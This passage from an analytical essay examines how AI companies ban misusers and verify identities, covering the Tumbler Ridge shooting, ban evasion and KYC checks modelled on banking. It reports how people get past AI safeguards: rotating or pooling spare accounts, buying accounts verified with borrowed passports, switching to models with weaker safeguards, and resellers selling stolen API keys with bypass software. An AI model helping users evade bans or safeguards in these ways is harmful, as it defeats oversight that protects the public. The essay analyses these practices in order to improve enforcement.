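Secrecy is harder to justify. Its main advantage is that it keeps people from learning how to evade detection. 袁 reports that Claude users in China swap theories about which internet addresses, time zones and language settings lead to a ban, and that a market in accounts has also developed. If Anthropic told banned users how it had detected them, their next accounts would last longer.

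But a company can name the rule someone broke, and often the conversation in which they broke it, without revealing how it found out. OpenAI once banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse" after the researcher had been reverse-engineering software (taking a program apart to see how it works). It restored the account 11 days later, apologised, and wrote that it had never prohibited reverse engineering. The ban was probably easier to contest because the researcher knew the accusation. Privacy is a good reason for OpenAI not to discuss bans on a public forum, but it doesn't justify withholding the reasons from the account's owner.

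AI companies could copy the UK's interim orders, which stop a doctor from practising while the case continues. They would suspend a dangerous account at once, tell the user which rule was at issue, and have a person decide any appeal before the ban became permanent. They could give businesses that depend on a model advance notice except in an emergency. If each review took 20 minutes, Anthropic's 398,000 appeals would have required about 140 full-time reviewers, which a company with quarterly revenue of $17 billion can afford. The company would probably need more reviewers, because more people would appeal if they expected a person to read their appeals.

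## What banned users do next

Closing an account prevents misuse only while the person stays out. Some banned users come back under another name, some move to a different model, and some presumably stop. AI companies often cannot tell which of these a user has done. In the best-known case, OpenAI did not discover a banned user's second account until after she had killed eight people.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

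On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in the town of Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia, Canada, shot and killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed a teacher's aide and five pupils aged 12 and 13 at the local secondary school before killing herself.

OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT about eight months earlier. Its vice-president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), described how the company handled her account in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February. OpenAI's software flagged the account in June 2025, and staff considered whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. They closed the account but did not tell the police, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence. CP24 (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that some of her posts described gun violence scenarios and had alarmed OpenAI's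 staff.

OpenAI has a system for recognising people who open a new account after a ban, but it missed her second account. The company found that account after the police announced her name, and then gave it to the police. O'Leary did not say when the user had opened it or what she had used it for, so it is unclear how long the ban kept her off ChatGPT, if at all.

O'Leary promised that OpenAI would better detect returning users, starting with the most dangerous, and review how readily the software flags violent activity. OpenAI would also set up a direct contact with the Canadian police. It had loosened its criteria for referrals in the months before the letter. Staff can now refer someone who may be about to commit violence even if the conversation does not mention a target, a method and a time. Under the looser criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June 2025.

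British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called this "cold comfort" for the families. He argued that AI companies could not be trusted to set their own thresholds and asked for a national minimum standard for reporting. Solomon said the federal government had not ruled out any option as it prepared measures on online harms.

Chiang's *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (2026) reports that 30 more people sued in September, when seven lawsuits by victims' families were already before a federal court in California. All 37 claims name both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The new plaintiffs include teachers and students who were at the school. They allege that OpenAI knew about the planned attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities, according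 to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). This contradicts O'Leary's account, in which staff saw no imminent plan. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that Eby accused OpenAI of walking away from mediation and that the province intends to join the litigation.

The case shows that a ban can fail even when both the software and the reviewers have caught the misuse. It does not show how often this happens, because the public learned of this ban only as a result of the killings, and OpenAI's bans for violent conversations do not make the news when the user then harms nobody. It is also not known whether a police visit in 2025 would have prevented the 2026 shooting, or whether ChatGPT contributed to it.

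Closing an account also stops the company from seeing what the person is planning, unless it recognises their next account. Someone planning a shooting does not need a chatbot to carry it out, so a ban alone may hide the warning signs without reducing the danger.

### Coming back to the same company

In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic said that in May it had banned the accounts behind a platform that gave life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. One grant application from the platform's users proposed altering the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that could make it spread more easily. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant any harm. The platform's operator regained access within days, and within weeks was working on the platform through new subscriptions under new names. The scientists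 could still reach Claude through other companies.

Large organisations can prepare for bans by keeping spare accounts. People affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used Claude's answers to train Alibaba's models, with traffic peaking at nearly three million exchanges a day. They had two main pools of fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, which contained nearly 5,000 accounts, they quickly moved their traffic to the second. When spare accounts are ready, the time a ban keeps someone out (r in the earlier formula) is close to zero.

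Individuals do this on a smaller scale. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news. Anthropic banned the accounts and wrote that it expected attempts to open more, so it built software to recognise the same pattern of behaviour. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that a banned influence operation, probably Russian, returned and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models.

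Such reports don't provide enough information to calculate a return rate. Anthropic's contains roughly 40 case studies, only two of which clearly describe an operator coming back after a ban. But the company can't distinguish an operator who gives up from one who returns undetected. It also published the report in September, only weeks after the latest bans, which left those operators little time to reappear.

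OpenAI's reports also leave out whether banned users return. In *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), OpenAI says it banned a scam network in Cambodia and made it harder for its members to return, but doesn't say whether any did. It had already reported other scam operations from Cambodia, including two in February, without saying whether the same people were involved.

Even a detailed investigation may not settle whether a user is new. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of accounts, probably Chinese, that made political cartoons. A social media account that posted one of the cartoons had also shared images from an operation OpenAI exposed in 2025. OpenAI decided that this was not enough to connect the group to the earlier operation.

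The companies also choose which cases to publish, and they tend to favour unusual ones. A Russian campaign that OpenAI described in August 2026 reached few people but was unusually elaborate, with its own index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. An ordinary scammer who loses one account and gives up is unlikely to appear in such a report. But companies also cannot report banned users whose return they fail to detect, and they have little reason to publicise those they detect late. The published cases could therefore make bans look either less or more effective than they are.

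Companies could make it clearer what banned users do next by publishing the share of banned accounts that they later link to a new account, and how long it took to find the link. The figures would still miss users who return undetected, but they would show whether detection was improving.

### Moving to another model

People can also switch models when one refuses to help them, without waiting for a ban. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who became prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to edit a progress report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI found out because the user was still using ChatGPT. If it had banned the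 user straight after the refusal, it might never have learned that the campaign went ahead.

The campaign achieved little. OpenAI found matching posts on several sites, but the videos on one YouTube channel had at most four views each. Many influence operations that do use ChatGPT or Claude also fail to find an audience, so this result does not show that ChatGPT's refusal weakened the campaign.

Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to extract cybersecurity skills from Anthropic's Fable model. When Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, Zhipu switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model because it considered their safeguards weaker. The platform for life scientists similarly used more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. A company's strict rules therefore protect the public less if another company offers a comparable model with looser rules.

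Some operations already use models from several companies at once. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people. In two weeks of April 2026, at least 25,000 real users talked to them. Other companies' models edited the profile pictures and suggested replies for human workers. A ban by one company would have stopped only part of this operation, so Anthropic contacted the other companies.

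Blocking access can still reduce harm if users switch to a weaker model. Anthropic found a researcher using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher had spent weeks using two of Anthropic's weakest models because filters on the stronger ones block such work. Anthropic estimates that the two models gave limited help, mainly clerical work on data analysis and study design. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but it is plausible given what the models can do.

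Banned users can switch to open-weight models, which limits what a ban can withhold. In late 2026 the best open-weight models, mostly Chinese, are some months behind the best closed ones. Someone banned from a leading closed model therefore loses that lead and the convenience of not having to run a model themselves. The lead may matter a lot for finding new software flaws, though not for writing phishing emails. But if the gap stays about the same, even someone permanently banned today will be able to download a similarly capable model sometime next year.

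Bans can also help preserve the gap. Alibaba used Claude's answers to train its Qwen models, some of which anyone can download. Anthropic found in its own experiments that training on a stronger model's answers can pass on dangerous abilities without the stronger model's safeguards, even when the answers contain little about dangerous subjects. Stopping this copying could delay access to those abilities for people Anthropic has never heard of.

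Some people with open-weight alternatives still prefer a closed model. The Chinese operators in OpenAI's June 2026 report used ChatGPT to write about American AI, although Chinese models were available. OpenAI does not know why. Their choice suggests that losing ChatGPT would have left them with a tool that was at least somewhat worse or less convenient.

A ban has even less effect if the user has already finished building something. A consultant in Mali used Claude to develop a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The system runs on local models, so the ban stopped the consultant's work with Claude but not the surveillance. Weapons developers in Yemen had also built simulation software that works without Claude. Anthropic writes that banning every linked account "shut down the whole operation" in its weapons cases, which seems too strong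 for the Yemen case.

### Evidence from social platforms

Researchers have measured the effects of bans more directly on social media and Wikipedia, where posts are public. In *You Can't Stay Here* (2017), Chandrasekharan and colleagues studied what happened after Reddit closed several hateful forums in 2015. More of the forums' users left Reddit than would be expected without the closures. Those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%, and the forums they moved to did not become noticeably more hateful.

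*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro et al., 2021) examined two Reddit communities that moved to their own websites after Reddit acted against them. Both became less active and attracted fewer newcomers. But members of one, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, showed more signs of hostility and radicalisation after the move, so that group may have become more extreme as it shrank.

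Evasion by individuals is harder to study. *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* (Niverthi, Verma and Kumar, 2022) examines 8,551 pairs of Wikipedia accounts in which the second belonged to someone whose first account had been banned. The new accounts often resembled the old ones in username, pages edited and writing style, which made it possible to match many of them automatically. However, the dataset includes only evaders who were caught, so it doesn't show how many were not.

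Bans would probably be less effective for AI than these results suggest. People who post hate speech want an audience and lose it when they move to an obscure website, whereas a scammer can get the same help from a chatbot with a new account. The Reddit studies also concern the closure of whole communities, whose members often kept their accounts. The Wikipedia study is a closer comparison, and it suggests that behaviour can reveal returning users. An AI company could look for similar patterns in requests, but it would have to analyse private conversations.

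### Telling other companies

A ban is more effective if other AI companies hear about it. OpenAI noticed a repeat offender on its own service and told Anthropic, which then found someone using Claude to write batches of 50 political posts meant to look like the views of ordinary Kenyans. Anthropic closed that account too. Without the tip, the operator could have kept using Claude after each OpenAI ban.

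Social media companies often see a different part of an operation than AI companies do. WhatsApp may hear from the people who receive messages, while an AI company can see how the messages are produced. A tip from Meta led OpenAI to a Russian user who was writing articles for African news sites, and one from WhatsApp led it to the Cambodian scam network exposed in July. In the dating app case, Anthropic gave Apple and Google information about how the apps had got past their reviews.

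Companies usually share indicators, such as web addresses, account names and typical phrases, that others can use to search their own services. The recipient can investigate before it bans anyone. But sharing happens case by case and depends on investigators having time. Companies rarely report what recipients did with the information, so outsiders cannot tell how often a tip leads to another ban.

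### Telling the police

The police can do things an AI company can't, such as visiting someone at home or seizing a weapon, but deciding whom to report is difficult. Suppose a company bans 10,000 people a year for violent conversations, and five of them will later attack someone. If it reports all 10,000, the police get 2,000 names for every real attacker. If stricter criteria cut the reports to 100, including two of the five attackers, the police get 50 names per attacker but never hear about the other three. These numbers are invented, but any threshold involves the same trade-off.

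With its looser criteria, OpenAI accepts more false alarms to miss fewer attackers. These false alarms may involve novelists, or people in distress who then stop confiding in anyone. Companies that fear lawsuits like those over Tumbler Ridge also have a reason to report too much. Eby's proposed national threshold would at least apply the same rule to every company. It would work best if the police also told companies which referrals had been useful, because companies can't improve their criteria without knowing the outcomes.

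Referral is less promising against criminals abroad and nearly useless when a government runs the operation. Some scammers also need help more than punishment. OpenAI found messages suggesting that people in the Cambodian network were trafficking victims who owed debts to the operators, and the messages also mentioned escape attempts.

### Suing the people who sell access

A company can also sue those who supply banned users with new access. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group in a federal court in Virginia. It alleged that the group had stolen customers' API keys for OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts, and had sold access along with software for getting around the safeguards. Buyers used them to make harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, the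 United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

Stopping a seller can cut off many users at once. Anthropic found one reseller serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. A lawsuit can also threaten a seller with damages far larger than the price of an account. But defendants in other countries may never appear in court or pay, and new sellers can replace them. Anthropic traced some of that reseller's logins to infrastructure also used by accounts it had banned earlier.

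### Should there be a shared list?

AI companies do not appear to share a list of banned users like the Data Bank, which records discipline against American health workers. The main argument for one is that it would make a ban a real penalty even for an individual, who could lose access to every major closed model instead of just a $20 account. It would also save each company from having to discover the same dangerous person on its own.

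A shared list of everyone banned would be a bad idea, though. Each wrongful ban could shut the user out of other companies' models. Many correct bans would be irrelevant elsewhere because companies have different rules. Someone who used Claude from an unsupported country, for example, may not have broken any other company's rules. Rivals that jointly refuse customers might also face challenges under competition law, and sharing personal data raises privacy problems.

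A narrower list seems more defensible. Companies could add users only for a few serious offences, such as planning violence or running large frauds, and only after a person had reviewed the evidence. They would tell users they had been listed, let them appeal to someone outside the company that listed them, and remove the entry after a fixed period unless there was new evidence. They would investigate a match rather than ban the user automatically.

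Even this list would mostly catch people who use their own names. The operator who returned to Claude within days used new identities, which would not have been on any list. A shared list can keep such people out only if companies know who is opening the account.

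## Checking who the customer is

Banks have faced the same problem for decades. In most countries they must check who a customer is before opening an account, to stop people from hiding criminal money behind a false name. The Financial Action Task Force, which governments founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, sets the international standards for these know-your-customer (KYC) checks.

### How banks do it

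When a small import company applies for an account at an American bank, the bank collects its name, address and tax number, then verifies them against official papers or a database. The bank also looks for the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company, because otherwise a criminal could stay anonymous by opening the account through a company. American rules generally count as beneficial owners anyone who owns at least 25% of the company, plus one person who runs it.

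The bank then rates the customer's risk. A bakery will probably get a low rating, while a business that moves cash across borders will probably get a higher one and face more questions and closer monitoring. If the bank later suspects a crime, it must report this to the Treasury Department, normally within 30 days, and must not tell the customer about the report. It often also closes the account. American financial firms filed about 4.6 million of these reports in the 2023 fiscal year.

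AI companies have adopted some of these steps but not others.

| Step | Banks | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer | Always | Official ID for some users only |
| Verify the identity | Always | For certain features, or after a flag or routine check |
| Find the beneficial owners | For most companies | Anthropic excludes firms controlled from unsupported regions |
| Rate the risk | Every customer | Mainly through special tiers for cybersecurity and biology |
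| Monitor | Payments | Requests and answers |
| Report suspicions | A legal duty | Mostly the company's choice |
| Close the account | Yes | Yes |

AI companies can monitor customers more closely than banks can. A bank can see that a customer sent $9,000 to a supplier in Cyprus but has to guess why, whereas an AI company can read the customer's request. But American law does not generally require AI companies to identify their users, and no regulator inspects the checks they do make. Banks, by contrast, can face very large fines for neglecting know-your-customer (KYC) checks.

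### Passports and selfies

Anthropic began checking some users' identities in April 2026, according to EconoTimes. As Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains, the user photographs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may also have to take a live selfie. Photocopies and digital IDs don't count. An outside firm, Persona, runs the check and stores the images.

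Anthropic may verify a user's identity when they try to use certain capabilities, or as part of routine checks on the platform. It may also do so when there are signs that someone is using Claude from an unsupported region or reselling access to it. Anthropic has since started verifying businesses too.

A privacy policy that took effect on 8 July allows Anthropic to ask users for an ID scan, a selfie and a facial geometry template, a set of measurements that software uses to compare faces. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that a company spokesperson said this affects only a small group of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and gives them a way to appeal. By the autumn, many users were reporting checks that did not look like appeals. Anthropic had not published the number of checks by 12 November, so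 nobody outside the company knows how common they are.

OpenAI began by verifying organisations that use its API. In April 2025, an analyst told IT Brew (2025) that the company was not verifying those organisations' individual users, which is still a weakness where many people share an account. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* now describes two checks. A business check compares the organisation's details with official registration or tax records and may include risk screening. An identity check requires a physical ID and sometimes a selfie. Depending on the product, one or both checks are required. OpenAI may also ask ordinary users for ID, and its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* states that the company makes no exceptions.

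A person can verify only one OpenAI account or organisation, and trying to verify more may lead to a block. This is probably the most useful rule for keeping banned people out. However, an organisation that fails verification normally keeps the access it already has. Someone OpenAI has banned can therefore try again with an ordinary account, and needs ID only if OpenAI asks for it or they want something more powerful.

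### What approved users get

Both companies do their most thorough checks on customers who ask for help with work that could also be an attack. Security professionals need to write and test exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw), but the usual safeguards block much of this work.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since October 2026. OpenAI has two tiers in Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme, and another two for its GPT-Rosalind biology models.

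| Tier | Who can get it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, checking software flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Writing exploits, authorised attacks on systems to test them |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |
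| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Fewer refusals from some GPT-6 models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals from stronger models, and specialised cyber models |
| OpenAI, Rosalind Discovery | Organisations | Everyday biology, such as data analysis and planning experiments |
| OpenAI, Rosalind Research | Organisations | Frontier biology with the newest Rosalind model |

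An individual who wants Defense Access shows ID and describes their work, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Red Team Access takes at least two weeks. A small firm that tests clients' security and has no formal accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, employ two testers with recognised certificates, and provide evidence of recent work, such as a client reference. Anthropic and the US government together review every application for Specialized Access.

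Losing a voluntary professional certificate could now make it harder for a small firm to get Red Team Access. If Anthropic also checked regularly that testers still held their certificates, a firm could lose its access to the model because of a professional association's decision.

Anthropic prohibits extortion and the mass destruction of data in all three tiers, even for approved customers. Everyone in the programme, except organisations that already have an exemption, must let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse.

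The programmes also make access harder to steal and less useful once stolen. Anthropic requires Defense Access customers to replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December it will stop accepting keys from them. Under the seven-day rule, the criminals who used one victim's key for about three weeks would have had to steal a new one at least twice. OpenAI requires individuals to use a physical security key, which is harder to steal remotely than a password. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber went to a small number of approved customers at first. The model accepts API requests only from internet addresses that OpenAI has approved.

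OpenAI makes its biology customers do part of the supervision. Under *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, which covers OpenAI's mainstream models, an organisation promises to have a channel for reporting misconduct, controls against dishonest insiders, and a named person who oversees access. It must report suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* adds that approving one lab does not approve the rest of its university. Eligible organisations anywhere in the world have been able to apply for GPT-Rosalind since September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026).

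### How they lose it

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a customer's approval at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Serving outside customers without permission is also grounds for removal. If an organisation exceeds the user limit for its tier, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back under the limit.

OpenAI's contract for organisations lets it suspend or end their cybersecurity access without a refund. Individuals can lose approval just by turning off a required security setting, and then have to verify their identity again and reapply. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* notes that people who don't meet the security requirements can still use ChatGPT, but with the standard level of model access.

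OpenAI has also withdrawn access because of its own mistake. After correcting a technical fault in its verification process, it removed the affected individuals' access to Daybreak Blue, apologised and invited them to reapply under the current rules, without guaranteeing that they would regain access. A medical board could not revoke a licence this way without a hearing, but these users lost much less than a doctor would, because they kept their ordinary accounts.

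One advantage of tiers is that a company can withdraw only the special access. It may hesitate to ban a customer over an ambiguous request, but it can return them to the standard safeguards with little harm to either side. However, a firm that sells security testing could lose contracts as a result.

### What a name adds to a ban

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks mainly make bans harder to evade and longer-lasting. If a company keeps a record of the identity behind a closed account, the person can't return with just a new email address. They have to borrow, buy or forge another identity, which takes time and money. The checks do little to detect misuse, since proof of identity doesn't show how someone will use a chatbot.

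In the earlier example, if having to find a new identity delays a misuser's return from one day to ten, the share of time they are blocked rises from 9% to 50%. Identity checks can also help a company notice that someone has come back. OpenAI missed the Tumbler Ridge killer's second account, but would have had a much better chance of linking it to the first if both had required her own ID.

Identity checks keep banned users out only if the company checks new accounts before they can do harm. If it waits for suspicious behaviour, a banned user who returns can misuse the service until they are detected again. Checking everyone at sign-up would prevent this, but the company would have to ask hundreds of millions of people for their passports.

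A known customer can also face consequences outside the service. Police with a valid legal order can find out who was behind an account, and a company can sue a customer whose name it knows. OpenAI's contract for cybersecurity access requires most organisations to cover other people's claims, without the usual limits on liability, if someone uses their credentials in breach of the terms. This could cost a security firm with assets and a reputation far more than the access is worth, but it does little to deter a criminal behind a shell company or a spy whose government protects them.

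### Renting a face

The Russian news site Life.ru (2026), citing the Telegram channel Baza, reports that middlemen in Russia charge 4,000 to 5,000 roubles to get a Claude account through verification with someone else's documents. They recruit citizens of Tajikistan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan on building sites and in other workplaces, and pay them a small fee to show their documents. Customers can still lose their accounts afterwards, according to the report, which is second-hand.

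At 80 roubles to the dollar, the service costs $50 to $63. In the earlier example, a scammer with a 90% chance of losing a $20 account expected to lose $18. If replacing the account also requires a borrowed identity, the expected loss rises to between $63 and $74, about four times as much. That is still trivial compared with the profit from a successful fraud, and far below the lawyer's $20,000.

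Borrowed identities are harder to catch than forged ones because the passport is genuine and the face in the selfie matches it. A company could ask for another selfie at a random later time, which would force the buyer to go back to the person who sold the identity. It could also limit each person to one account, so that nobody could sell their identity more than once per company. Prices should then rise as willing sellers become harder to find. A company may later ban the seller for something a stranger did.

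The black-market price of a verified account would be a useful measure of how well the checks work. Companies could buy some accounts and publish what they paid.

### How well KYC works in finance

The best experiment on identity checks tested firms that set up shell companies, which exist mainly on paper and can hide who owns money. International standards say these firms should find out who their customers really are. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants who wanted to form a company and sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 of these firms in about 180 countries.

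The researchers randomly chose which version of the email each firm received, so differences in the replies show the effect of the wording. Some emails came from a customer in a country with little corruption. In others, the customer worked in government procurement in a corrupt country or had links to places associated with terrorism. Others mentioned the international rules or offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

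Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States. Reminding firms of the rules made them no more likely to comply, even when the email mentioned penalties. Offering extra money made them less likely to ask for certified documents.

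The email exchanges in the study stopped before a sale was finished, so some firms might still have asked for documents before completing the paperwork. But the study shows that a written rule achieves little if nobody checks whether businesses follow it. Resellers of AI access are in much the same position as these firms, since they earn money from each customer and may never hear about the harm a customer causes. A reseller that promises OpenAI or Anthropic to vet its customers may not do so unless the AI company tests it, for example by sending fake customers.

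Shell companies are also a direct problem for AI companies that verify businesses, because a shell company has a genuine name, address and registration number. Many American states don't record who owns a company, and in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from a new duty to report their owners. So Anthropic's rule against firms controlled from unsupported regions depends on information that may be very hard to get.

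Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, tried to measure the results of the whole system. Authorities recover about $3 billion of criminal money a year, or 0.1% of an estimated $3 trillion. Banks and other businesses spend roughly $300 billion on compliance, about $100 for every dollar recovered.

The $3 trillion figure is little better than a guess, because criminals hide their finances. But even if the true total were only a third as large, authorities would still recover just 0.3% of it. The compliance costs are also uncertain.

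A more serious objection is that the system has purposes other than recovering money. Bank records help convict people of the original crime, and banks' questions may lead some criminals to give up or to pay launderers a large commission. Pol's ratio leaves out these effects. Measuring them would require knowing how much crime there would be without the checks, and no country offers a clean comparison. Although the estimate is good evidence that KYC intercepts very little money, it only weakly supports the claim that KYC deters nobody.

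AI companies might be better at stopping misuse than banks are at stopping money laundering, since they can read their customers' requests. They might also be worse at it, because a banned misuser can switch to a downloaded model, while a launderer who wants to buy a house usually has to use a bank at some point.

### When companies drop whole groups

Banks that fear fines sometimes refuse entire categories of customers instead of judging each one, which is called de-risking. In a 2015 World Bank survey, three-quarters of large international banks said they had cut back the accounts that foreign banks hold with them to send payments abroad. The US Government Accountability Office (2018) estimated that 80% of banks along the Mexican border had limited or refused accounts for customers they considered at high risk of money laundering. Regulation isn't the only cause, since banks also closed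 accounts because those accounts made little profit.

If a bank's customer brings in $100 a year and checking them properly costs $150, the bank loses money even if the customer is honest. AI companies have the same problem with cheap subscriptions, and a bigger one with free accounts.

Reports from Russian users in October 2026 look similar, though they may not have the same cause. On 1 October, users in Russia, where Claude isn't officially available, began reporting bans. Their letters mentioned suspicious signals, according to The Moscow Times' Russian service (2026). Later that month, Russian passport holders living elsewhere complained too. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a Russian citizen in New Zealand, where Claude is available, with a four-year visa and a paid subscription. Anthropic closed his account immediately after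 he uploaded his passport.

Others in Georgia and Armenia told similar stories. One published a letter in which Anthropic cited violations of its usage policy without specifying them. Anthropic had not commented on the complaints, and its published rules restrict the use of Claude by location, not citizenship.

Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) notes that no independently verified evidence shows nationality alone caused the bans. Anthropic may have treated a Russian passport as a sign that the user lived in Russia. Meduza reports that the bans affected people abroad who lacked a residence permit, which would fit that explanation. Some of these users may also have opened their accounts in Russia, which would break the regional rules wherever they live now. Public reports may also miss Russians who passed the check, since they had no reason to post about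 it.

Some Chinese passport holders report that they kept their accounts after an identity check. One user passed on 31 October but lost the account after a second review on 12 November, the day Anthropic's new regional policy took effect. These reports suggest that Anthropic doesn't automatically ban everyone with a Chinese passport, but users can't predict from them whether they will keep their own accounts.

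If the problem is where people live, Anthropic could accept other proof of residence, such as a visa, lease or payslip. Collecting passports could have let Anthropic keep Fable running for verified Americans in June, but the same records would make it much easier to exclude people by nationality in future.

Other people are shut out because they lack the required documents. The World Bank estimated in 2023 that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity, many of them children. Even people with valid documents can fail the check. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes using a Taiwanese identity card, which is in Chinese, to verify an account with an English name. The system reported a mismatch and would not let the developer try again with a passport. This is one person's account, but OpenAI confirms that its staff can't manually override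 a verification result. Letting staff correct such errors would not help misusers much.

### Privacy and stolen documents

An ID check connects a person's legal name to conversations that may cover their health, marriage or politics. Some people will stop asking about these subjects, and dissidents have good reason to worry about who might later obtain the records. Anthropic says it uses the data only to confirm identity and meet legal and safety obligations, not to train models. Persona stores the images, but Anthropic can view them when needed, for instance during an appeal.

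Storing the images with Persona reduces what a thief could get from Anthropic but makes Persona a more attractive target. In October 2025, the chat service Discord said that a breach at an outside contractor may have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs, which the contractor had used to handle appeals about users' ages. People can't change their faces as easily as a stolen password, and a thief can use stolen ID images to open accounts in someone else's name. SC Media also reports criticism of how long Persona keeps data and of its ties to Peter Thiel, who has invested in both Persona and Anthropic.

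Companies could delete images of identity documents soon after a check and keep only a scrambled code that lets them recognise the same document later. This would preserve most of the benefit for enforcing bans but make disputed cases harder to review.

*Personhood credentials* (Adler et al., 2024) proposes that a trusted issuer, such as a government, give each person one digital credential. When the person signs up for a service, the credential produces a pseudonym that is always the same for that service but cannot be linked to their name or to their pseudonyms elsewhere. An AI company could ban the pseudonym without learning who the person is, and the person could not simply get a new pseudonym.

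Pseudonymous credentials would make bans last longer with much less loss of privacy. But people could still rent them out, and someone with credentials from several issuers could return several times. The approach also gives up legal consequences, because neither the police nor a court could easily find the person behind a pseudonym. It therefore seems better suited to ordinary chat accounts than to models that can write exploits.

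### Government rules

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The rule would have covered American providers and foreign resellers of their services, and required them to identify beneficial owners and report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. By mid-2025, the department had not issued a final rule.

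AI companies cannot ban people who run open-weight models on rented servers, but such a rule would reach some of them. However, the proposal would not have covered American customers, and foreign customers could have used a provider outside the United States.

The government has sometimes selected customers more directly. In June 2026, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to customers approved by the Trump administration, at the administration's request, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). It is hard to imagine officials vetting every customer of a mass-market product this way.

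A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese AI companies had been able to use such chips abroad without importing them.

To comply with the rule, data centres will need to know who is really renting their machines, which gives them a reason to run KYC checks. The rule should be easier to apply than one for chatbots, because few customers rent that much computing power and each contract is worth enough to justify a proper investigation. The hardest part will probably be finding out who owns a company set up to hide its owner, which firms failed to do in Findley, Nielson and Sharman's experiment.
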